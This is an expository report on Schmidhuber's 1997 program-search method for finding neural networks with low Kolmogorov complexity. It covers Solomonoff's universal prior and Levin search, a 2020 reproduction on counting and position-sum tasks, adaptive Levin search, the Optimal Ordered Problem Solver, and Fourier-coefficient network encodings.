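# Schmidhuber's 1997 paper on finding neural networks with low Kolmogorov complexity

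## Simplicity measured by program length, from Solomonoff (1964) to the early 1990s

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, described how to find a neural network without training it. A computer searches for short, fast programs that print the network's weights, and keeps the programs whose networks fit the training examples. The paper directly tried out, on very small problems, the idea that among networks that fit the same data, those with short descriptions tend to be right about new data. Researchers still cite the paper for this because the idea now appears in explanations of deep learning.

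A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest case, it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Training usually means gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary weights and shifts them in small steps that reduce the error on a set of examples. A network fits the examples when it gets them right, and it generalizes when it also gives correct outputs for examples not used in training.

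Fitting the training examples is often easier than finding weights that work on new inputs. Piepenbrock (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, reproduced one of the 1997 experiments, in which a network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and 100 weights, and should output the number of inputs that are 1. The three training examples give three equations in 100 unknowns, so infinitely many weight settings satisfy them, but only the setting with every weight equal to 1 is correct on all inputs. Gradient descent has little chance of finding it, because an input that is 0 in all three examples has no effect on the error, so its weight stays at its initial value. Something besides the data has to favour the all-ones setting. Such a preference is called inductive bias.

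Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, needs a measure of simplicity. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate the difficulty by asking whether x^100 + 1 is more complicated than ax^17 + bx^2 + cx + d. The first polynomial has a higher degree, but the second has more terms.

### Program length

Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 arrived independently at much the same answer. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

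K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, and l(p) is the length of program p in bits.

A program of a few instructions can print a list of 100 weights that all equal one. If the weights are instead digits from 100 throws of a ten-sided die, the list almost certainly has no program much shorter than a copy of itself, which takes about 332 bits (100 × log₂ 10). There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^n strings of n bits can have a program that saves more than ten bits. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, accept that almost all possible problems have only complex solutions, which no method finds quickly. Everything that follows depends on their hope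 that problems with simple solutions are common in "our regular universe", which is an assumption about the world.

The length of a program also depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This holds because putting an interpreter for V's language in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is. That fixed constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can matter completely for a single short one. As the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff Induction*, the gap between the two complexities can be as large as one likes if the computers are chosen after the object. For example, someone could build a computer with a one-symbol instruction that prints the 100 random digits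 above. A list of 100 weights is a short object, so the choice of instruction set (the primitive operations from which programs are built) also matters in the 1997 method.

No program can compute K for every object. Suppose one could, and it were a million bits long. A few extra lines would turn it into a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds two million bits. Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs are two million bits or shorter. But the new program is barely longer than a million bits and prints a string that supposedly needs more than two million, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints an object gives an upper bound on its K, but no general method can establish that no shorter program exists. A search through all the shorter programs may never finish, because some programs run forever and no general test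 identifies them.

### The universal prior

Solomonoff wanted the measure for prediction. In Bayesian reasoning one starts with a probability for each hypothesis, the prior, and revises it as data D arrive:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior probability but not how to choose it. Li and Vitanyi attribute two centuries of bitter dispute about Bayesian methods to this gap.

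Solomonoff's proposal was to let a computer and a coin fill it. Feed a universal computer a random program, one coin flip per bit. The universal prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so

P(x) = Σ 2^(−l(s))

where the sum runs over the programs s that print x, leaving out any that merely extend another program already in the sum. The shortest program contributes the largest term, so P(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

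When the examples are noise-free, a hypothesis either agrees with the data, so that P(D | H) = 1, or contradicts them and is ruled out. The remaining hypotheses keep the order that the prior gave them. A weight list with a 20-bit program has a prior probability of at least about one in a million, while an irregular list that needs 332 bits has about 2^(−332), which is smaller by a factor of roughly 10^94. If both fit the three examples, the patterned list remains more probable by the same factor. Each irregular list is improbable, but there are enormously many of them. Solomonoff's own rule predicts by a weighted vote of all the remaining hypotheses, so the 1997 method's shortcut of picking out single short programs need not give the same answer.

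The advantage of this prior over others is that it never falls far below any computable rival. For every computable probability distribution μ there is a constant c > 0 with P(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for all x, and c depends only on the length of the program μ needs. Solomonoff used this to derive a bound on prediction errors, which he restates in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper drawn largely from a 1984 workshop talk. If a program of b bits describes the true source of a binary sequence, the squared differences between the universal prior's predictions and the true probabilities add up, on average, to less than b ln √2, or about 0.35b, however long the sequence is, so the errors must approach zero. The bound is much weaker for small samples. With b = 100 it allows a total of about 35, and since a single squared difference is at most 1, the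 first 34 predictions could all be completely wrong. In that case the bound guarantees nothing about predictions made after only three training examples.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, holds that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework with a "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal choice" of prior. "Unique" is hard to defend because, as Sterkenburg points out, each universal computer yields its own universal prior, and two of these priors can disagree about a given sequence by any factor. He also doubts that simplicity explains the prior's reliability, since the proof uses only the inequality P(x) ≥ c·μ(x), and one can write the same priors in forms that don't mention short programs. His objection seems right for the narrower problem of choosing among weight lists after a few examples, since the universal prior turns the question of which prior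 to use into the question of which computer to use. That may still be progress, because a small general-purpose instruction set leaves less room to build in the answer than a hand-made prior does.

### Adding running time: Levin complexity and Levin search

The universal prior is as uncomputable as K, and for the same reason. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, found a way round this by charging programs for their running time. In the notation of Schmidhuber and colleagues, the Levin complexity of a solution s is

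Kt(s) = min over programs q of [ −log P(q) + log t(q, s) ]

P(q) is the probability of guessing program q, and t(q, s) is the number of steps q takes to compute s. With coin-flip programs and logarithms to base 2, the term −log P(q) is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time raises the score by 1, as does adding one bit to the program. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30, which is better than the 35 scored by a 15-bit program that takes about a million steps. Unlike K, this quantity is computable. Once some program has produced s with a score of 30, only finitely many programs could score lower, and each would have to produce s within a known number of steps.

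Levin recalls being excited by Kolmogorov's use of a universal algorithm to define complexity, and noticing that a similar construction gives, for any search problem, an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor. He published this result in 1973. The version of Levin search common in machine learning works as follows.

1. Set a time budget T = 1.
2. Run every program q for at most P(q)·T steps and test whatever it prints.
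3. If an output solves the problem, stop. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

Suppose there are three programs, A, B and C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Only C solves the problem, and it needs three steps.

| Budget T | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

C finishes in the phase with T = 32. A program that never halts can't hold up the others, because it runs only until its share of each budget is used up.

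Because the budget doubles with each phase, the search finds a solution program q with running time t in fewer than 4t/P(q) steps. The probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so a phase with budget T takes at most T steps. The program q succeeds in the first phase where P(q)·T ≥ t, that is, where T ≥ t/P(q). The previous budget, T/2, was too small, so T is less than 2t/P(q). The earlier budgets, 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + T/2, add up to less than T, so all phases together take fewer than 2T steps. (Solomonoff gives 2t/P(q), which is the worst case for the last phase alone.) Although every phase restarts every program, Schmidhuber notes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that roughly half the total time still falls in the final phase. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, t/P(q) is about a billion.

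The logarithm of t/P(q) is −log P(q) + log t, which is the expression in the definition of Kt. Levin search therefore finds solutions in approximate order of their Levin complexity, starting with the simple and fast ones.

Solomonoff explains the time shares with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize, but bets differ in price and in their chance of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before the first win should always take the bet with the highest probability of winning per dollar. With computing time in place of dollars, the rule is to try programs in decreasing order of P(q)/t. Although t is not known in advance, the doubling budget comes close to that order.

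"Optimal up to a constant factor" is a statement about families of problems. Suppose some program q solves every instance of size n in f(n) steps, including checking. P(q) is the same for all instances, so Levin search needs at most (4/P(q))·f(n) steps. As the instances grow, its time therefore grows no faster than that of the best program, even if that program is unknown. The drawback is the constant, which doubles with each further bit of q. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, counts this among several of Levin's results with running times exponential in the length of certain programs. When the task is to find one network with 100 weights, no problem size is growing, so the theorem doesn't help and only t/P(q) matters.

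The theorem also does not cover generalization. The search stops when it finds a program whose output passes the test, and for a neural network the test is whether the network's outputs match the training examples. Any reason to expect the network to succeed on new inputs has to come from the prior.

### How neural network researchers measured simplicity before 1995

Researchers who trained neural networks already used several notions of simplicity. The most common was weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training error. In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior on the weights, centred on zero. David MacKay and others developed this interpretation in the early 1990s. A refinement used a mixture of several bell curves as the prior, which encouraged the weights to cluster around a few shared values.

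Another approach, Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, favours the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data with its help. Li and Vitanyi derive a form of it as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the principle to the weights of a network in 1993. A year later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* to argue for networks whose error barely changes when the weights change slightly. A weight that can be off by 0.1 without harm needs only one decimal place. Stating a weight to four places takes about ten more bits, or about a thousand more for 100 such weights.

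All of these methods can run alongside gradient descent without too much extra computation, but program search cannot. In the abstract of the 1997 paper, Schmidhuber objected that they lack the "power, universality and elegance" of measures built on Kolmogorov complexity, and that most earlier approaches, especially the Bayesian ones, leave the researcher to choose a suitable prior. The network with 100 inputs supports his first objection. Among the weight settings that fit three examples, weight decay favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives weight 0 to every input that was never switched on, although the correct weight is 1. A mixture of bell curves could handle 100 equal weights, but not a list in which each weight equals its own position (1, 2, 3 and so on). Those weights are large and all different, so a method that penalises each one separately gives the list a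 high total penalty, even though a program can print it with a short loop.

The objection depends on the kind of network. In *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied looped networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. He proved that when the weights have fixed precision, the smallest weight norm that suffices to output a binary string matches the string's Kolmogorov complexity up to a logarithmic factor. The weights of such a network can encode a program, so penalizing the weights amounts to penalizing program length. The single layer of 100 weights has no loop, so the pattern has to come from outside the network.

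## The 1995–1997 method, worked through on the counting task

Schmidhuber first described the method in a 1994 technical report at the Technical University of Munich. He then presented it at the 1995 International Conference on Machine Learning in a nine-page paper, *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*. The 17-page journal article, *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, followed in July 1997, after he had moved to IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano. The later title replaces "solutions" with "neural nets", but the method can search for anything that a program can print and a test can check.

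The method searches for a program that prints the network's weights. It generates a candidate program, runs it on a small simulated machine until it halts or runs out of time, and loads the printed numbers into the network as weights. It then tests the network on the training examples and accepts the program only if the network gets every example right. The search doesn't use partial successes to choose which programs to try next.

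The program need not get longer as the network grows. A loop that prints 100 equal weights can also print 10,000, and only the running time increases. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, later described the 1995 and 1997 programs as an assembler-like language for encoding networks, in which short descriptions can specify networks of any size.

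### The machine and its 13 instructions

Assembler-like instructions are close to what a processor does, such as copying a number, adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the program. Piepenbrock, who reproduced the experiments with Simon Brugman in 2020, lists the 13 instructions as follows, where a, b and c are addresses of memory cells.

| No. | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | JUMPLEQ a b c | If the number in a is at most the number in b, continue at c |
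| 1 | OUTPUT a | Print the number in a as the next weight |
| 2 | JUMP a | Continue at a |
| 3 | STOP | Halt |
| 4 | ADD a b c | Put the sum of a and b into c |
| 5 | GET_INPUT a b | Copy the a-th input value into b |
| 6 | MOVE a b | Copy the number in a into b |
| 7 | ALLOCATE n | Add n work cells |
| 8 | INCREMENT a | Add 1 to the number in a |
| 9 | DECREMENT a | Subtract 1 from the number in a |
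| 10 | SUBTRACT a b c | Put the difference of a and b into c |
| 11 | MULTIPLY a b c | Put the product of a and b into c |
| 12 | FREE n | Give up n work cells |

A program is a row of whole numbers in cells 0, 1, 2 and so on. An instruction pointer marks the current cell. The machine reads the number there as an instruction and the numbers after it as its arguments, carries out the instruction, and moves on. Each instruction, including its arguments, takes one time step. A program keeps intermediate results in work cells, which have negative addresses. It can read its own cells as ordinary numbers, but it can write only to work cells.

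A program starts with no work cells and must allocate any it needs, up to five at a time. It can free them later. It can also end its own run with STOP or prolong it with a jump, though the search still sets an upper limit on the time. The 1997 abstract calls such programs "self-sizing" because they influence their own storage and running time.

### Drawing programs at random

The method in the 1997 paper draws programs at random instead of listing them systematically, as Levin search does. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, explains how to guess a program without first choosing its length. The program tape begins as a single square, and the machine adds a random symbol only when its reading head moves on to a new square. When the machine halts, the program is whatever it has read.

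The same idea works with numbered instructions. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a closely related machine that draws an instruction when the pointer reaches a cell, then draws its arguments, and ends the run if the result breaks the syntax rules. Each argument can take as many values as there are instructions. If there are 13 instructions and all values are equally likely, each cell contributes a factor of 1/13, so a particular four-cell program has a probability of 1/13⁴, or 1 in 28,561.

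Drawing programs at random has much the same effect as giving each program a share of the time, as Levin search does. A program of probability P comes up about once in every 1/P draws. If each run may last up to t steps, a solution that needs t steps appears after at most t/P steps on average, and the running time of Levin search depends on the same quantity. Since nobody knows t in advance, the time limit has to vary or grow.

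The random version needs no record of what it has tried, so it repeats programs. When all instructions are equally likely, one draw in 13 begins with STOP and ends at once without printing anything. Systematic listing avoids most of this waste. According to Piepenbrock, Schmidhuber reported very similar results with systematic listing and preferred it when speed mattered. Norbert Jankowski worked out a systematic version in 1995, which the 2020 reproduction follows.

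### A four-cell program that counts

The counting task is the one from the start of the report, in which a single linear unit must learn from three examples to count how many of its 100 inputs are on. The program [1, 0, 2, 0] prints the correct weights, 100 ones:

1. The pointer is at cell 0, which contains 1, the number for OUTPUT. The argument in cell 1 is 0, so the machine prints the number in cell 0. That number is 1, and it becomes the first weight.
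2. The pointer is at cell 2, which contains 2, the number for JUMP. The argument in cell 3 is 0, so the pointer returns to cell 0.
3. The machine repeats these two steps, and each round adds another weight of 1.

After 200 steps the network has its 100 weights. The program has no stop instruction, so at step 201 it tries to print a 101st weight, and the machine halts with an error because there is no place for it. The search treats this as a normal ending and tests the weights. If the machine draws its programs at random, the program is complete after four numbers, because from then on the pointer visits only cells that are already filled.

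This solution works partly by luck. The program reads the weight 1 from its own code instead of computing it, which works because OUTPUT happens to be instruction number 1. If OUTPUT had been number 5, the same method would have printed fives. The other four-cell solution, [1, 1, 2, 0], does not depend on the numbering. It prints the number in cell 1, which is 1 because the argument is its own address. Both programs are short because they read code as data. A machine that kept code and data separate would need extra instructions to produce the number 1.

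### What the 2020 reproduction did

Piepenbrock tests all valid programs of one cell, then two, and so on. A program that reaches the end of its cells without halting stays on the list, and the next phases extend it. Each new program gets 512 steps, and the allowance doubles in every later phase. Without this initial allowance, Levin's rule would give a program of l cells only 2^(k−l) steps in phase k, so a four-cell program that needs 201 steps would not finish until phase 12. By then the list would include programs of up to twelve cells. Starting at 512 steps is sensible because printing 100 weights takes at least 100 steps, but it also greatly reduces the number of runs reported below.

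The reproduction also limits the work tape to 10 cells, compared with 1,000 in the original. More work cells mean more valid addresses for each argument, and the number of programs grows very rapidly with their length. Neither four-cell solution uses a work cell, so the limit did not determine the counting result.

The search ended in phase 4 after 74 runs and 17,384 steps. It found the two programs above, and both generalized perfectly. The 74 runs include only those that ended by STOP, by an error or at the time limit. The published lists of all four phases contain 145 starts, about half of them programs that reached the end of their cells and waited for an extension. Of the completed runs, 29 looped until the time limit, and these took 16,896 steps, or about 97 percent of the total. Without a time limit, the search would have got stuck on the two-cell program [2, 0], which jumps to its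 own beginning forever.

Piepenbrock gives each solution a "complexity" of 9.30, the sum of its four cells and the natural logarithm of 201. This number is not in bits and can't be used as Levin complexity, because it gives an extra cell the same weight as a 2.7-fold increase in running time, although an extra cell with 13 equally likely values makes a program 13 times less probable. If each cell counts as log₂ 13 bits, the program scores 14.8 bits for its length and 7.7 for its time, about 22.5 in total. Similarly, the reported "space probability" of 1/74 is one divided by the number of completed runs, not the chance of guessing the program. Some of this confusion predates the reproduction, as Piepenbrock could not work out how Jankowski had calculated the complexity values in his own paper.

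### Gradient descent on the same three examples

If the three equations are independent, the weight settings that satisfy them form a 97-dimensional space, and the training error is zero everywhere in it. The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on its starting weights.

Suppose it starts with all weights at zero. Each step changes the weights by a combination of the three input patterns x₁, x₂ and x₃, so the result always has the form

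w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃

This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Any other solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all three patterns, and adding that vector increases the sum of squares.

If three random patterns each switch on about half of the inputs, any two patterns share about 25 active inputs, and the three coefficients are each near 1/2. An input that was on in one example gets a weight of about 0.5, an input on in two gets about 1, and an input on in all three gets about 1.5. About an eighth of the inputs were never on, and their weight is 0. This network gives the correct count on the training examples, but on a new random pattern with 50 inputs on, it will typically output about 37 or 38.

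But the outcome depends on the choice of examples. If the first pattern switches on inputs 1 to 30, the second inputs 31 to 60 and the third inputs 61 to 100, their sum is the list of 100 ones, and gradient descent from zero generalizes perfectly. It also does so whenever some other combination of the three patterns equals the all-ones list, for example when a single pattern switches on all 100 inputs. Random examples almost never allow this. The chance that three of them switch on every input at least once is about one in 630,000, and even then there may be no combination that equals the all-ones list.

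The 1997 abstract describes the generalization results on some toy problems as "unmatchable by previous neural network algorithms". For random examples, this is a fair comparison with gradient descent on 100 separate weights. It is less convincing against a network whose designer makes all the inputs share one weight, because any one example with at least one input on then determines that weight. However, the designer must already suspect that the inputs are interchangeable, and the program search was not given that information. It used a general-purpose machine on which a very short program happens to be enough to print equal weights.

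### Why a short program should be right about new inputs

The two solutions are credible partly because the search tried so few candidates. A list of weights that is wrong at all 100 positions can still give the right count on a random example if its errors cancel, but the probability is at most 8 percent, and for three independent examples it is at most about one in 2,000. The 72 unsuccessful runs printed very few weights or none, so their lists were wrong nearly everywhere. The chance that any of 72 such lists would pass all three tests is below 4 percent. A search through millions of candidates would have no such protection against lucky passes, so the experimenter would need more examples.

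This reasoning assumes only that the examples are random. It explains why an early fit is probably correct, but an early fit can be expected only if the task has a short solution, and Schmidhuber stated explicitly that almost no tasks do.

Schmidhuber repeats the argument from his 1994 report on the method. Suppose the task is to learn a relation between bit strings, with the cases split into a training set and a test set. For almost all such relations, the shortest program that computes the test answers is about as long as the list of answers. Giving the program the training set does not help, because short programs are just as scarce whatever extra input they receive. So for almost all relations, the training set contains no information about the test set, and no learner can generalize.

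Suppose someone chose the linear unit's correct weights by rolling a ten-sided die 100 times. There are 10^100 possible lists of weights, but with 13 values per cell there are only 30,940 programs of up to four cells, so the chance that any of them prints the correct list is less than one in 10^95. Three equations are a weak test, so long before the search reached a program for the correct weights, it would almost certainly find a shorter one that fits the examples by accident, and on an irregular task like this the method would return a simple but wrong answer.

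So the method depends on the regular world that Schmidhuber assumed. He suggested that the world may be regular because a short algorithm runs it. In his essay on computable universes, he argues that the algorithm behind our universe is probably short, since its history so far has been regular and the universal prior gives most of the probability to short programs. That argument is circular if it is meant to justify the prior, which already favours short programs. He also points out that regularity is not sufficient for learning, since a universe of only an endless row of commas has a very short program but is too simple for anything in it to learn.

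## Harder tasks and attempts to scale the search, 1995–2012

In the 1997 paper's second task, the linear unit again has 100 inputs and three training examples, but it must add up the positions of the inputs that are on. If only inputs 3, 10 and 50 are on, the correct output is 63. The unit gets every input right only if each weight equals its own position, so the program has to print 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Piepenbrock found one program of up to eight cells that does this, [7, 1, 8, -1, 1, -1, 2, 2]:

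1. ALLOCATE 1 (cells 0 and 1) creates one work cell, with address -1 and starting value 0.
2. INCREMENT -1 (cells 2 and 3) adds 1 to the work cell.
3. OUTPUT -1 (cells 4 and 5) prints the number in the work cell as the next weight.
4. JUMP 2 (cells 6 and 7) goes back to cell 2, so the next round prints 2, the one after that 3, and so on.

The run ends after 303 steps, when the program again tries and fails to write a 101st weight. Schmidhuber's own program differs only in its last cell, which makes it jump back to cell 0 and so allocate another work cell in every round. This was possible with his machine's 1,000 work cells but is not with the reproduction's ten.

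The reproduction needed 34,341 runs, compared with 74 for the counting task, and about seven million steps to work through all programs of up to eight cells. With this many candidates, lucky passes are a greater risk than they were in the counting task. If a wrong list can pass three tests with a probability of up to one in 2,000, 34,341 runs could produce about 17 false solutions. There were none, probably because most wrong programs print few weights or small ones, and the target is typically around 2,500.

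### What each extra cell costs

Lengthening the program from four cells to eight multiplied the number of runs by 464, or about 4.6 for each added cell. This per-cell factor is below 13, the number of instructions, because the reproduction skips obviously invalid programs. At the same rate, a 20-cell solution would take about three trillion runs. The true number would be higher because longer programs have more valid addresses to choose from.

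The last experiment in the 1997 paper repeats the position task with two instructions replaced. READ_WEIGHT, which reads a weight back, replaces GET_INPUT. WRITE_WEIGHT a b, which copies the number in a into the weight whose number is in b, replaces OUTPUT. OUTPUT keeps track of which weight comes next, but with WRITE_WEIGHT the program has to do this itself. The shortest solutions have nine cells. Piepenbrock found two of them, and the search took 227,417 runs, 6.6 times as many as before. Both use the work cell as the value to write and as the number of the weight. They differ only in whether they write first or increment first.

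The change would affect the counting task much more. With WRITE_WEIGHT, a list of 100 ones also needs a counter, and the obvious program for it, [7, 1, 8, -1, 1, 4, -1, 2, 2], is nine cells long instead of four. On the original machine, equal weights are far simpler than weights that equal their positions, but changing two of the 13 instructions makes the two kinds about equally simple.

A different machine can also make the position task much easier. In cybertronai's *levin-add-positions*, a reimplementation with only six operations, the solution takes three: load the position, multiply it by the input, and add the result to the total. The search found this program after 58 candidates, and it was right on all 200 new inputs. If all operations are equally likely, the program has a probability of 1 in 216, while a given program of eight cells, each with 13 equally likely values, has a probability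 of about 1 in 816 million. The machine goes through the 100 inputs and keeps track of the current position, so the program needs no loop or counter. This is legitimate as engineering, but it builds much of the solution into the machine before the search begins.

Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, regard this trade-off as unavoidable. A general language makes the search slow, and a language that speeds it up has assumptions about the problem built in. They point out that if the fastest program for a problem is 50 bits long, Levin search takes about 2^50, or 10^15, times as long as running the program. With 13 possible values per cell, 50 bits is only about 14 cells. If such a program runs for a millisecond, the search takes around 30,000 years.

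Their remedy was to give short codes to a few powerful instructions suited to the problem. In their test on 100 logic problems, these instructions were two existing solvers, one of which could run from different random starting points. The combination takes at most about three times as long as the better solver does on its first attempt, but a search like this only chooses between finished algorithms.

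Schmidhuber wrote in the abstract of *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* that much remained to be done to make large-scale applications and "incremental learning" feasible. Incremental learning uses the solutions of earlier problems to solve later ones faster.

### Adaptive Levin search

Plain Levin search tries the same programs in the same order whatever the task, and it learns nothing from a success. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, changed this by making instructions more probable after they had appeared in a successful program. Let P_ij be the probability of choosing instruction j at position i. After each success, adaptive Levin search updates every position i of the successful program:

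P_ij ← P_ij + γ(1 − P_ij) if the program has instruction j at position i

P_ij ← (1 − γ)P_ij for all other instructions

The learning rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With nine instructions and γ = 0.2, the probability of an instruction that worked rises from 0.11 to 0.29, and each of the others falls to 0.09. A program of four such instructions becomes about 46 times more probable, and programs that share some of its instructions also become more probable.

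In the maze experiments, the programs controlled an agent directly instead of printing a network. Schmidhuber and colleagues first ran plain Levin search on a maze with 952 free fields, where the agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the fields to its left and right were free. Eight of the nine instructions made the agent walk until it sensed a given condition, then either turn or keep its direction. The ninth was a jump that repeated earlier instructions a set number of times. After 97,395,311 steps, the search found a four-instruction program for a shortest path of 127 steps. The program makes the agent walk to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, and repeats this until it has done so six times.

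Two variants of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation, had similarly limited information and had not solved the maze after a billion steps. A third variant, which always knew the agent's exact location, needed only 694,933 steps on average, about 140 times fewer than Levin search. So program search did better where the agent could not tell similar places apart and the route happened to be regular. It also used instructions designed for walking along corridors, which are too limited to form a universal language.

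Schmidhuber tested the adaptive version on a smaller maze with seven goals, each further away than the last. Plain Levin search took 27.8 million steps to find all seven. After practice on the first four, five and six goals, adaptive search found all seven in 289,000 steps on its first attempt at the full set. Its entire run, including practice, took 1.8 million steps.

Learning from earlier goals could also slow the search. When the fifth goal was added, a version that kept its probabilities from the first four goals needed 487,000 steps, while a version that started again from equal probabilities needed only 382,000. The search had come to give too much weight to the instructions that solved the old goals, and at high learning rates it failed to find many goals at all. The success-story algorithm was therefore added as a safeguard. It undoes changes to the probabilities unless the rate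 of reward has gone up since they were made. With it, the first search for all seven goals took 230,000 steps, and only 63 changes were still in force at the end, compared with 996 without it.

This was progress on incremental learning, though only within a single maze. It did not help with large networks, because the programs no longer produced networks.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber posted the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver in 2002 and published it in 2004. By then he considered the adaptive method's updates heuristic and prone to overfitting. The new method permanently stores each successful program and lets later programs use it, instead of adjusting probabilities by a fixed rule after each success.

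For each new task, half of the search time goes to programs that extend the most recent successful program. The other half goes to programs that start from scratch, which must also solve all the earlier tasks. Any program can call stored code, or copy and edit it. It can also change the probabilities of the instructions that the search will add to it next, so the search can discover new ways of searching. If the old solutions are useless, the split does little harm, because programs that start from scratch still get half the time.

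The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate them all. Starting from scratch with 71 instructions, the method could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer.

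Schmidhuber then trained the method on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, for n from 1 to 30. For the first five cases, it kept lengthening the same clumsy program. At n = 6, finding a new program took less computation, and the short recursive program it found also solved the remaining 24 cases without further search. This training took about 0.3 days. Within a few more days, the method found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi while working on the three-disk case, and that solution worked for all 30 cases.

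The first three instructions of the ten-instruction Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solver, several of which are also needed for the Hanoi recursion. The program doesn't call the solver itself. Schmidhuber estimates that raising these probabilities made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that the search would otherwise have taken years.

The Hanoi result is the clearest success of incremental learning in this line of work, but it depended heavily on the choice of practice task. Schmidhuber also gave the method a convenient description of the pegs and raised the probabilities of some instructions by hand. He notes that the method does not generate its own easier subtasks, and that a badly chosen series of tasks can take more time than it saves. He adds that, with hindsight, one could keep only the seven instructions the Hanoi recursion needs and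 solve the puzzle for ten disks within an hour without any practice.

Even when earlier programs are reused, search time still grows exponentially with the length of the new part of the next program. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might find 200 additional bits of program in a minute but would need centuries to find 300. The Hanoi solution is large only in its number of moves, and the experiments again involved no neural networks.

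### Weights as a few frequencies

In 2010, Koutník and colleagues returned to searching for networks, using a much narrower language to describe them. They represented the table of weights by the strengths, or coefficients, of a few wave patterns, much as image compression represents an image. A short string of bits sets these coefficients. The first coefficient shifts all weights together, the next ones add gradual slopes, and later ones add finer detail. A fixed formula turns the coefficients into weights, so decoding a description always finishes, and the search can go through all strings in order of size.

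What counts as simple also depends on the language here. One coefficient is enough for 100 equal weights. An eight-cell program can print the weights 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, but reproducing them exactly in the new language would take 51 of the 100 possible coefficients. The new language favours smooth patterns that need not be exact, which suits many control tasks.

A standard task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, here for 100,000 time steps. In the harder versions, there are two poles, or the network isn't given the speeds of the cart and pole. One neuron was enough in every case.

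| Task | Bits for the coefficients | Coefficients | Networks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole, speeds visible | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| One pole, speeds hidden | 6 | 3 | 290 |
| Two poles, speeds visible | 16 | 6 | 773,070 |
| Two poles, speeds hidden | 17 | 5 | 1,229,012 |

The eighth candidate solved the first benchmark, so that result is better evidence that the task is very easy than that the method is good. In the last row, the network has five weights and five coefficients, so the wave patterns did not reduce the number of values needed. The description was short only because each coefficient had three or four bits.

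The T-maze task tested generalization more directly. An agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and must remember it until the junction at the far end, because the signal determines which way to turn. The search accepted networks that succeeded in a corridor of length 5, and the researchers then tested them at lengths 50 and 1,000. A seven-neuron network with a 19-bit description, the 85,838th candidate, succeeded at all three lengths, while a four-neuron network with a 21-bit description succeeded only at length 5. The better network has 77 weights and the other has 32, so choosing the one with fewer weights would have been a mistake. This fits the idea behind the 1997 paper, but two networks whose descriptions differ by two bits are weak evidence.

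Koutník and colleagues also tested whether the wave patterns themselves made the search easier. On the easiest pole task, with a network of six weights, they compared 100 random guesses at the weights with 100 random guesses at the coefficients. Guessing the weights succeeded 24 percent of the time. Guessing two or three coefficients succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Guessing one never worked, because a single coefficient makes all six weights equal, and equal weights can't balance the pole. With five or six coefficients, the success rate fell below 24 percent. So the gain came from leaving coefficients out, and a problem that needs most of them is harder to solve this way than by searching the weights.

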